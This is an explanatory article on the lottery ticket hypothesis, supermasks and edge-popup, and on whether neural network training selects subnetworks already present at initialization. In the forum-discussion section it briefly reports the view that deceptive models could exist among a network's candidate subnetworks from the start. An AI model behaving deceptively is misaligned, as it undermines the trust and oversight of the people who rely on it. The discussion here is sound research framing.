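# Lottery tickets and supermasks: does training a neural network select a subnetwork that was already there?

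## Subnetworks, masks and what selection would mean

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, untrained artificial neural network, whose connections start at random strengths, contains a much smaller network that could learn the task alone, as well as the whole network does and in no more time. The name comes from the idea that the small network drew lucky starting values. Other researchers then found small networks inside random ones that perform a task far better than chance without any learning. Both findings bear on an older question of whether training builds what a network needs or mostly picks out something the network had from the start.

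### Weights, random starts and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It consists of simple units, the neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function with a bend in it, without which a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, a set of notes for high-school readers, write the output of neuron $i$ as

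$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the layer before, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $b_i$ is the bias.

Training usually starts from weights drawn at random, which are called the network's initialization. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) gives the code for a network with 64 inputs, layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and 10 outputs, which makes 2,720 weights. The program draws each weight between −1 and 1 and divides it by the number of neurons in the layer it feeds, so the 2,048 weights of the first layer fall between −1/32 and 1/32. Small weights keep the sums near zero, where that network's bending function is steep enough for it to learn at a reasonable speed. The weights are random so that the neurons in a layer differ, because neurons that started out identical would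 receive identical corrections and stay identical.

Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random batch of training examples, computes for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

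$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the batch and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats with fresh batches, often for tens of thousands of steps. The rule moves every weight according to its own gradient and contains no term for a subnetwork. The dispute is over whether it still has the effect of choosing one.

### Pruning and masks

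Researchers came to subnetworks through pruning, which *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) defines as setting weights judged unimportant to zero. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters. Unstructured pruning, which most lottery ticket work uses, removes individual weights. Magnitude pruning applies the simplest serious criterion, removing the weights closest to zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes it as the most intuitive method, widely used and "often surprisingly effective".

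Pruning can remove more than 90 percent of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy. But when researchers retrained the pruned network from new random weights, it usually did worse than the full network. Frankle and Carbin started by asking why a pruned network can represent an accurate solution but usually doesn't learn an equally accurate one when trained this way.

A mask records which weights go and which stay. It is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per weight, and multiplying each weight by its entry removes the weights marked zero and leaves the others alone. If $\theta_0$ stands for all $N$ initial weights and $m$ for the mask, the resulting subnetwork is

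$$f(x;\, m \odot \theta_0), \qquad m \in \{0,1\}^N$$

where $x$ is the input and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The dense network is the full one, with a mask made entirely of ones. A subnetwork in this sense is a mask together with the values of the surviving weights, so the same mask laid over a different random draw gives a different subnetwork.

Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 80 percent sparsity, 20 percent remain. The original papers use the term differently, so it is easy to get backwards. Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share remaining, which Arora and Teuscher (2025) call density in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*.

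### Four weights, sixteen masks

Suppose a network has one input $x$, two ReLU neurons A and B, one output that adds up what it receives, and no biases. Its four weights are randomly set to 0.9 from the input to A, −0.6 from the input to B, 1.1 from A to the output and 0.8 from B to the output. Because ReLU turns negative values into zero, A responds only to positive inputs and B only to negative ones. The network outputs $0.99x$ when $x$ is positive and $0.48|x|$ when $x$ is negative.

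Suppose the task is to return $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The dense network is nearly right on positive inputs and wrong on negative ones. A mask keeps or removes each of the four weights, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 masks. Each of the two routes from input to output contributes to the output only if both its weights are kept, so the 16 masks produce only four different functions.

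| Routes left open | Number of masks | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| A only | 3 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 | 0.48 |
| neither | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Three masks turn the random network into an almost perfect solution by removing some weights and leaving the rest unchanged. The sparsest of the three removes 50 percent of the weights.

Now suppose the task is to return $3x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. No mask solves this, because the best output any mask gives at $x = 1$ is 0.99. Neither subnetwork does the task well before training, but the one through A is promising because SGD can teach it the task by raising its two weights until their product reaches 3. The subnetwork through B cannot learn the task. On positive inputs, neuron B outputs zero and the gradient of both its weights is zero, so these inputs don't change the weights.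 On negative inputs, training only shrinks B's output towards zero.

Each additional weight doubles the number of masks, so a network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ of them. Twenty weights give more than a million masks. For the network with 2,720 weights, the count has 819 digits. For Lenet, a small image classifier with about 266,000 weights that Frankle and Carbin used in their first experiments, it has about 80,000 digits. Fixing the share of weights that remain, $\kappa$, reduces the count to the binomial coefficient $\binom{N}{\kappa N}$. This is 6 for two weights out of four, but it still has about 58,000 digits for Lenet with 20 percent of its weights remaining. Arora and Teuscher call a direct search of this space intractable for any nontrivial network.

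The large number of masks does not by itself show that a large random network contains a good subnetwork for almost any task. Many masks are duplicates, as the table illustrates, and nine of the sixteen leave a network that computes nothing. Subnetworks also overlap heavily. Any given weight survives in exactly half of all masks, so a training step that changes one weight changes half of all subnetworks at once. Training therefore cannot strengthen one subnetwork and leave all the others unchanged, as it could if they were separate competitors.

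### Selection and instruction

The contrast between choosing and shaping comes from immunology. When a foreign substance, called an antigen, enters an animal's body, antibodies appear that fit it, even if the substance is artificial and none of the animal's ancestors can have met it. From 1930 an influential explanation was the template theory, in which the antigen serves as a mould for the antibody. *The Immune System*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, compares this to a tailor who makes a suit using the customer as the template. This is called instruction, because the environment shapes a new variant. In 1955 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed a rival theory in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation*. As *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* recounts it, Jerne's theory was that the blood already holds small amounts of antibodies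 against a broad range of antigens, and that the antigen only picks out the one that fits, which the body then makes in quantity. Choosing among existing variants in this way is called selection. In 1967 Jerne listed other cases in which biologists had first assumed instruction and later found selection, among them the origin of species and the resistance of bacteria to drugs. He asked whether the nervous system might be next, so that "perhaps learning is not learning either". Gerald Edelman, another immunologist, later built a theory of the brain on selection among groups of neurons.

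For a neural network, the training data are the environment, and the subnetworks present at initialization are the possible repertoire, the set of variants that exist before experience acts on them. SGD resembles instruction at the level of individual weights, since the data determine the direction and size of every change. It could still amount to selection at the level of subnetworks, if the changes together mainly strengthen one subnetwork and weaken the rest. The immune system, however, creates new variants while it selects. Antibody-producing cells mutate as they multiply, and the antibodies that appear late in an infection usually fit better than the early ones. In a later chapter, *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Cziko objects to writers who take selection to mean that every useful variant was there beforehand. The argument over lottery tickets concerns that narrower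 kind of selection, from a repertoire fixed at initialization. A network that doesn't select from a fixed repertoire could still learn through some repeated cycle of variation and selection.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of lottery tickets often run together three claims:

(a) Good subnetworks exist at initialization.

(b) Some subnetworks train well from initialization.

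(c) Ordinary training works by finding such subnetworks and developing them.

Claim (a) is about performance with no weight training. A supermask is a mask that makes an untrained random network perform far better than chance. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) calls subnetworks that reach competitive accuracy without weight training "strong lottery tickets". Claim (b) is the hypothesis Frankle and Carbin tested. Their winning ticket is a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original random weights, matches the dense network's accuracy within the same number of steps.

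Claim (c) appears in the same paper as an "untested conjecture". Frankle and Carbin suggest that SGD finds weights that happen to have good starting values and concentrates its training on them, but they repeat in their discussion that they do not show this empirically. The conjecture would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, because more weights make more combinations, and so more chances that one of them starts well. The toy network is also more likely to start well when it has more neurons. To learn $3x$, it needs at least one neuron whose incoming weight is positive. If positive and negative draws are equally likely, the chance that every incoming weight is negative is one in four with two neurons and about one in a thousand with ten.

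Claims (a) and (b) are independent. A subnetwork can perform well immediately and still be a poor starting point for training. Arora and Teuscher note that the subnetworks found by edge-popup, a method for learning supermasks, do not respond to further training of their weights. In the other direction, Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if tickets succeeded because their weights started close to their final values.

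Claim (c) also does not follow from (a) and (b) together. In (a), a search algorithm finds the mask, or a mathematician proves that one exists. SGD on the dense network does not run that search and may arrive at a solution unrelated to the mask. In (b), the ticket trains alone, with every other weight held at zero, whereas in the dense network those other weights change too and contribute to the output. Using tickets as evidence for (c) also risks circularity. Frankle and Carbin obtain their masks from trained networks, with what they call "heavy use of training data", so the mask is partly a product of the process that (c) is meant to explain. Evidence for (c) would have to come from the ordinary training of a dense network, and would have to show that the parts that contribute most to the trained network's output already had an advantage at the start.

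Some papers do not keep (a), (b) and (c) separate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, state the hypothesis as (b) and report that many works have proved it "both empirically and theoretically", but most of the existence proofs they describe concern subnetworks that need no training, which is (a). *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) moves from (b) to (c) within a paragraph, describing the dense network as a search space in which training algorithms identify the winning tickets. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes the same move more cautiously, suggesting that training "resembles identification of a pre-existing subnetwork" where researchers have observed tickets, and presenting this as an empirical regularity, not a theorem.

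### Three views of training

On the selection view, training with SGD mostly picks out subnetworks that were already good or promising at initialization, strengthening them and suppressing the others. Large networks would then learn well because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

On the construction view, training must first create the useful weights, because the random values of a large network do not contain them. Supporters of this view can cite Arora and Teuscher, who report that in deeper networks the standard pruning procedure finds trainable subnetworks only if it resets the surviving weights to their values from slightly after initialization.

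On the intermediate view, a trained network inherits something from its initialization that is looser than a subnetwork, such as the signs of its weights or the region where training will end. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) gives an example from toy networks, in which winning tickets correspond to locations that already lie near the network's final internal codes, and training develops some of these locations and rejects others.

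## Winning tickets: sparse subnetworks that train well from the start

The first evidence for the selection view comes from the experiments of Frankle and Carbin, who also put their hypothesis in a precise form. As a dense network trains, its loss on a validation set, made up of examples kept out of training, falls at first and later rises as the network begins to fit accidents of the training set. Suppose this loss is lowest at step $j$, when the network's accuracy on test examples is $a$. The subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$ then trains on the same examples and has its own lowest validation loss at step $j'$, with accuracy $a'$. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis,

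$$\exists\, m:\quad j' \le j,\quad a' \ge a,\quad \|m\|_0 \ll N$$

where $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. In words, some mask leaves far fewer weights, and the subnetwork it leaves is at least as accurate after at most as many steps.

The hypothesis claims only that a winning ticket exists, so a failed search for one doesn't refute it. A network so oversized that any tenth of its weights could learn the task would satisfy all three of the hypothesis's conditions, so those conditions don't require lucky initial values. To show that a ticket succeeds because of its initial values, an experiment has to change those values while keeping the mask fixed.

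### How iterative magnitude pruning finds a ticket

Frankle and Carbin searched for tickets with iterative magnitude pruning (IMP):

1. Draw random weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, remove the 20 percent of the surviving weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Return every remaining weight to its saved value in $\theta_0$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when few enough weights remain.

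Step 4 discards the changes training made to the surviving weights. Only the mask passes from one round to the next, and the ticket is the final mask together with the original random values.

Each round keeps 80 percent of what the previous round left, so after seven rounds the share remaining is

$$0.8^7 \approx 0.210$$

or about 21 percent. For Lenet, the small image classifier, the exact figure is 21.1 percent, because Frankle and Carbin pruned its output layer at half the rate. That layer has only 1,000 of the 266,200 weights, so the difference is tiny.

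The procedure takes a lot of computation because it can mean training a network 15 or more times in a row. Frankle and Carbin also tried one-shot pruning, which trains the network once and then removes all the unwanted weights together. One-shot pruning also found winning tickets, but repeated rounds found smaller ones. In another variant, they carried the trained weights over from round to round and returned them to their initial values only at the end. The resulting subnetworks learned more slowly and lost accuracy sooner as they shrank.

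### Lenet and three convolutional networks

The first experiments used Lenet on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Frankle and Carbin trained for 50,000 steps and averaged their results over five runs. They measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest, which is where early stopping would end training.

| Rounds of pruning | Weights remaining | Ticket compared with the dense network |
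|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.3% | learns faster and is more accurate |
| 7 | 21.1% | early stopping comes 38% sooner, the largest gain in speed |
| 9 | 13.5% | accuracy is over 0.3 percentage points higher, the largest gain |
| 15 | 3.6% | speed and accuracy are back at the dense network's level |

By the end of the 50,000 steps, nearly all the networks classified every training image correctly, yet winning tickets were still up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on test images. So besides learning faster, they generalized slightly better.

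Frankle and Carbin found larger gains on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, including Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, which have two, four and six convolutional layers.

| Network | Weights | Largest gain in speed (weights remaining) | Largest gain in accuracy (weights remaining) |
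|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times faster (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times faster (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times faster (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

All three stayed above the dense network's average accuracy as long as more than 2 percent of their weights remained.

### The same mask with new random weights

These results don't show whether the tickets train well because of their masks or their initial weights. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so pixels near the edge carry little information, and a mask that removes their connections might help regardless of the values of the remaining weights. Frankle and Carbin therefore kept each ticket's mask, drew new random weights for it three times, and trained the resulting networks.

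On Lenet, with about 21 percent of the weights remaining, the reinitialized networks took 2.51 times as long as the tickets to reach their lowest validation loss, and roughly one and a half times as long as the dense network. They were also half a percentage point less accurate than the tickets. Their accuracy fell below the dense network's at 21.1 percent remaining, while the tickets' accuracy stayed above it until 2.9 percent. The toy network of four weights suggests why. Its subnetwork through neuron A can learn to return $3x$ because A's incoming weight happens to be positive. Redrawing that weight makes it negative half the time, and the same mask then leaves a network that cannot learn the task.

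A ticket's mask had some benefit even without the original initial weights. Reinitialized Lenet tickets still did better than subnetworks with the same number of weights in random places. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, moderate pruning did not hurt accuracy, and sometimes improved it, even with new weights. In the convolutional networks overall, though, subnetworks with a ticket's mask and new weights were no more accurate than those with a random mask.

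Frankle and Carbin ran several experiments to find out what was good about the initial values. In most layers, weights that started out large were more likely to survive pruning, which suggests removing the smallest weights before training. But the subnetworks this produced did even worse than reinitialized tickets. Drawing new weights from the ticket's initial values, which preserved the mix of large and small values, helped little. It evidently matters which connection has which value, though the values need not be exact. Adding random noise half as large as the typical spread of a layer's initial weights barely changed a ticket's accuracy, and tickets with noise three times that spread still beat reinitialized networks.

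The control is limited as evidence for the selection view because IMP fitted the mask to the original weights, not to the newly drawn ones. The comparison shows that a ticket's mask works better with its original initial values than with new ones, but not that those weights already stood out before training.

### Deeper networks need a gentler start

At the usual learning rate of 0.1, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets when they used IMP on VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights, or Resnet-18, whose extra connections let signals skip layers. The pruned VGG-19 networks did no better with their original weights than with new ones.

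Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 brought back much of the earlier pattern. VGG-19 subnetworks stayed within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy with as little as 3.5 percent of its weights. But the best Resnet-18 tickets at the lower rate reached only 89.5 percent accuracy, while the dense network reached 90.5 percent at the higher rate.

The remedy was warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first several thousand steps. With 10,000 steps of warmup to a rate of 0.1, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as few as 1.5 percent of its weights. Resnet-18 needed 20,000 steps and a peak rate of 0.03, and its tickets matched the 90.5 percent accuracy with 27.1 percent of the weights. Frankle and Carbin found no settings that produced winning tickets for Resnet-18 at a peak rate of 0.1.

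This version of Resnet-18 has 271,000 weights, about as many as Lenet, so the difficulty cannot come from the number of weights alone. The original values seem to help only if the first training steps are small enough not to spoil them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) later found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that in large-scale settings, subnetworks reach full accuracy only when they start from weights that have already had some training.

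New random weights are also less of a handicap in a very large network. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that VGG-19 could lose up to 80 percent of its weights, restart from new random values and still match the dense network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original values made a clear difference when they pruned further. They suggest that a heavily oversized network doesn't need lucky initial values until pruning has removed most of its spare weights.

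### Replications and extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent replications support the basic result but differ on how much the initial values contribute. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* describes a small replication on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The dense network reached 84.87 percent accuracy. Subnetworks trained from their original initial weights reached 84.86 percent with half the weights remaining and 83.72 percent with a tenth. When the smaller subnetwork started from new random weights instead, it reached 80.92 percent. This gap of 2.8 points is clear, but the paper compared original and new weights only at 10 percent remaining, where the subnetwork was already less accurate than the dense network.

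Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a bell-shaped probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. The spread of the network's outputs indicates how uncertain it is. IMP needs a new rule for choosing which of these weights to remove, and Kuhn and colleagues compared three scores: the size of the mean, the mean's size divided by the standard deviation, and a sum of the two that favours uncertain weights. They tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG11) and a small vision transformer, an image classifier built on the attention mechanism used in language models. They pruned each network over 20 rounds, until 1.2 percent of the weights remained. The first two scores worked well. With at least 10 percent of the weights remaining, the pruned networks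 matched the dense ones in almost all cases. The third score did badly on the transformer.

As controls, Kuhn and colleagues drew new weights and, separately, shuffled the masks. One version of the shuffle moved the surviving connections to random places within each layer, so every layer kept the same number of weights. The original tickets did best throughout, but in the two convolutional networks, both new weights and shuffling within layers gave comparable accuracy. Much of the benefit there therefore came from how many weights each layer kept. In the vision transformer, only the original mask with the original weights performed well. The evidence that tickets depend on a lucky draw of initial weights is thus strong for the vision transformer and rather weak for the convolutional networks. All of these experiments used CIFAR-10, whereas vision transformers usually train first on much larger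 collections of images.

Kuhn and colleagues also copied tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian ones. In the convolutional networks, the copied tickets did about as well as tickets found by Bayesian training, but in the transformer they did worse. Bayesian training takes several times longer, so finding the ticket in an ordinary network first saved up to half the computing time.

Other extensions use the word "ticket" more loosely. *One Loop, Two Gains* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2026) adds pruning to active learning, in which a program repeatedly selects examples for people to label and then retrains its network from scratch. The pruned networks matched their dense counterparts with as little as 5 percent of the weights. But the method switches some removed weights back on at random before each round, and after pruning it keeps training the remaining weights from their trained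 values. The resulting network can be small and accurate without having been trained alone from its initial weights, so it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than Frankle and Carbin's tickets.

Kölle, Klingert and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Variational Quantum Circuits*, studied simulated quantum circuits, whose adjustable parameters play the role of weights. On Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, a circuit with 198 parameters kept its 97.5 percent accuracy with 26 percent of its parameters. On a wine data set, pruning to 32.7 percent of the parameters raised accuracy from 45 to 80 percent. An ordinary neural network of similar size reached 98 percent on the same data without pruning, so the unpruned circuit had trained badly and would have been easy to match.

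Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude from the wider literature that the hypothesis holds broadly. They doubt that it matters in practice, because nobody has a good way to find tickets without training the dense network first. They quote Frankle, who said in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets", but added that the lottery ticket paper still had lessons for how to do science.

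Why tickets train well is less settled. *Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling* offers one possible reason. Across several image classifiers, pruning reduced the coupling between weights, or how much the effect of changing one weight depends on changes in the others. Smaller networks that had never been pruned did not show the same pattern, so having fewer weights is probably not the whole explanation.

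### From tickets to a picture of training

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights," but they did not test this, and none of these experiments does either. The conjecture drew more interest than the hypothesis on LessWrong, a forum where many writers discuss AI safety, because, if true, it would help explain how training shapes every network.

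In *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2021 post, Alex Flint took the conjecture to mean that much of what matters in training happens at initialization. On this reading, a dense network is an ensemble of very many sparse subnetworks, some of which have an unexplained property that makes them easy to train. SGD implicitly identifies these, trains them and gives them more weight, while reducing the influence of the rest. Flint cautioned that a ticket starts out untrained and changes a great deal during training. Flint also considered this account compatible with the usual one, in which SGD adjusts the whole network to reduce its loss, and noted that a subnetwork that would do well alone need not have its output represented anywhere in the dense network, where every neuron mixes the contributions of many subnetworks.

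John Wentworth, another forum writer, described the general idea in a comment on Flint's post. In all versions of the hypothesis that interested him, initialization fixes a set of candidate models and SGD mostly raises the weight of one of them, so training is "a selection process rather than a construction process". He thought this mattered for safety because any deceptive models among the candidates would be there from the beginning and would not have to develop step by step.

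*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, by Rauno Arike, collects several proposals that use the conjecture to explain puzzles about neural networks. Neel Nanda considered circuits made of two parts, neither of which reduces the loss without the other. It is hard to see how SGD could start building either part. But if a rough version of one happens to exist at initialization, the other is immediately slightly useful, and improving either part then makes the other more useful. Evan Hubinger suggested that very large networks generalize well because SGD can concentrate on winning tickets and ignore the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the conjecture would imply that larger networks keep solving harder problems, since they contain more tickets. Arike notes that the answer also depends on how fast the smallest adequate ticket grows as tasks get harder.

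Arike mainly argues that such explanations depend on the conjecture, because a good subnetwork can exist without SGD finding it. The explanations also don't count as evidence for the conjecture, because the same puzzles have other possible explanations.

Daniel Filan had made a similar objection in April 2021, in the discussion under Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Frankle and Carbin did not show that a ticket's weights end up with the same values when the rest of the network trains alongside it. Suppose the toy network must again return $3x$ for positive $x$, but now has a third neuron C with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.6. The route through A initially contributes $0.99x$ and the route through C contributes $0.30x$. Either could learn the task alone. If they train together in very small steps on the squared error, they stop when their contributions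 add up to $3x$, with about $2.30x$ from A and $0.70x$ from C. Both contributions have grown by a factor of about 2.3. SGD has not selected one route over the other, and neither computes the answer alone, although pruning C and retraining A from its initial weights would yield a good ticket.

A commenter on the same post, Razied, argued for the other side. The weights that IMP removes might have been catalysts, useless in the final network but necessary for training it. Since tickets train well without them, they apparently were not. This inference is fair for the ticket's own training but less convincing for the dense network's, because the removed weights took part in the runs that determined which weights would survive.

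In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth himself rejects the literal version of the conjecture, that a random network already contains a subcircuit that recognizes dogs. In the discussion, he explained that a subnetwork found by pruning detects dogs only after the other connections are removed. While those connections remain, the subnetwork's neurons do not respond to dogs, so nothing leads SGD to strengthen them for that purpose. Abram Demski replied that this condition is too strict, because SGD could also build on a combination of neurons that together respond to dogs, even if no single neuron does.

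The disagreement is partly about what counts as a subnetwork being "there" at the start, but some of it can be tested. Hannah Pinson's *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which favourable starting conditions let some neurons grow larger weights than others. Arike describes a test from Filan that compares a mask found by training the dense network and pruning it with one found by searching the untrained network directly. If the two were almost identical, Arike writes, that would be very strong evidence for the conjecture.

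## Supermasks: good subnetworks found without training any weight

A winning ticket still has to be trained, so finding one doesn't show how much of a solution a random network already contains. Subnetworks that performed well before any weight had changed would be stronger evidence for the selection view. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found such subnetworks in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, while testing which steps of Frankle and Carbin's procedure were essential.

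### Masks taken from a trained network

Zhou and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and made a mask that kept the weights that were largest after training. They applied this mask to the original random weights and tested the network without retraining it. It classified nearly 40 percent of the digits correctly. An untrained network gets about 10 percent right, the same as guessing among ten classes, and a random mask doesn't improve on that.

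A weight that changes sign during training has the wrong sign when reset to its initial value. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a mask that kept only weights that were large after training and had not changed sign. This raised accuracy on MNIST to 80 percent. On CIFAR-10, where guessing also gives 10 percent, the best such mask reached 24 percent.

They did better still by giving every surviving weight in a layer the same size and keeping only its original sign, a scheme they call signed constants. Accuracy rose to as much as 86 percent on MNIST and 41 percent on CIFAR-10. These masks therefore depend mostly on the signs of the initial weights, which the same paper also found to matter when tickets are retrained.

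These masks, like those of winning tickets, are weak evidence that training selects a subnetwork that was already there, because they come from a network that has already learned the task.

### Masks learned as probabilities

Zhou and colleagues next learned masks directly, with every weight frozen at its initial value. Each weight $w_i$ has an adjustable number $m_i$, which determines the probability $p_i$ of keeping that weight:

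$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i}}, \qquad w_i' = w_i\,b_i, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } p_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At each training step, the program in effect tosses a biased coin for every weight and runs the network with only the weights it keeps. SGD then adjusts the numbers $m_i$ and leaves the weights unchanged. The learning rates had to be between 20 and 100, hundreds of times higher than usual for weights. The method gives no direct control over sparsity, but different starting values of $m_i$ produced masks that kept between 11 and 93 percent of the weights.

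Rescaling the remaining weights also helped a good deal. Removing weights shrinks the sums that reach the next layer, so Zhou and colleagues multiplied each layer's remaining weights by the total number of weights divided by the number kept. If half the weights remain, each one doubles in size. The table shows percentage accuracy for networks with signed constants and for the same networks with ordinary trained weights.

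| Network | Mask from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 86.3 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 37.4 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 39.7 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 41.0 | 65.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Once the mask was learned, the original random weights did nearly as well as signed constants. Without rescaling, they reached 95.3 percent accuracy on MNIST and up to 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10. These figures are slightly high because each is the best result across all the sparsities tried, but the gap to trained weights is small.

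### Edge-popup, step by step

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the coin tosses were holding the method back. In a large network, the program will almost never see the same subnetwork twice, which makes its gradients unstable. Their alternative, called edge-popup, involves no chance once the weights and scores have their starting values:

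1. Draw random weights and freeze all of them, including those of the first and last layers.
2. Give each weight a score.
3. In each layer, keep the $k$ percent of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
4. Run a batch of training examples through this subnetwork and compute the loss.
5. Update every score, including those of the removed weights, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 needs a trick. A weight's mask entry jumps from 0 to 1 when its score enters the top $k$ percent and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is zero and gives SGD nothing to follow. Edge-popup uses the straight-through estimator, which applies the real zeros and ones when computing the output but, when computing gradients, pretends that the mask entry equals the score. For the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the update is

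$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

where $s_{uv}$ is the score, $w_{uv}$ the frozen weight, $Z_u$ the output of $u$, $I_v$ the sum entering $v$, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The product $Z_u w_{uv}$ is what the connection adds to $I_v$, or would add if it were in use. If a larger $I_v$ would reduce the loss, the scores of connections with positive contributions go up. A removed connection can therefore climb back into the subnetwork, which is where the name comes from.

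The toy network with four weights can illustrate a single update. Its task is again to return $x$ when $x$ is positive, and edge-popup keeps one of the two weights in each layer. Suppose it keeps the weight into neuron A in the first layer. In the second layer, the weight from B has a score of 0.50 and the weight from A has a score of 0.30, so edge-popup keeps the one from B. The two kept weights don't form a path from input to output, so the network outputs 0.

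Now a training example arrives with $x = 1$, for which the right answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals 0.5, and its gradient with respect to the output is $0 - 1 = -1$. Neuron A outputs 0.9 and neuron B outputs 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, the new scores are

$$s_A = 0.30 - 0.3 \times (-1) \times 0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.597$$

$$s_B = 0.50 - 0.3 \times (-1) \times 0 \times 0.8 = 0.50$$

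The connection from A now has the higher score, so it replaces the one from B. The output becomes 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.00005, although no weight has changed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swap would have taken three steps.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like this reduces the loss on the current batch, provided that the rest of the subnetwork stays the same and the loss is smooth enough. To overtake a kept connection, a removed one must gain more score in the update, and each connection's gain is proportional to the fall in loss that its contribution is predicted to bring. This prediction assumes that the loss changes linearly. In the toy example, it gives a fall of 0.99, about twice the real one. A connection contributing more than 2 would also have been swapped in, and it would have increased the loss.

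### ImageNet and the right comparison

Ramanujan and colleagues also tested edge-popup on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept 30 percent of the weights in three random networks. They compared weights drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a standard choice, with signed constants, where only the sign is random.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy, Gaussian | Accuracy, signed constants |
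|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random and masked | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101, random and masked | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random and masked | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% |

When trained normally, ResNet-34 reaches 73.3 percent accuracy with 21.8 million weights, ResNet-50 reaches 76.1 percent with 25 million, and Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1 percent with 69 million.

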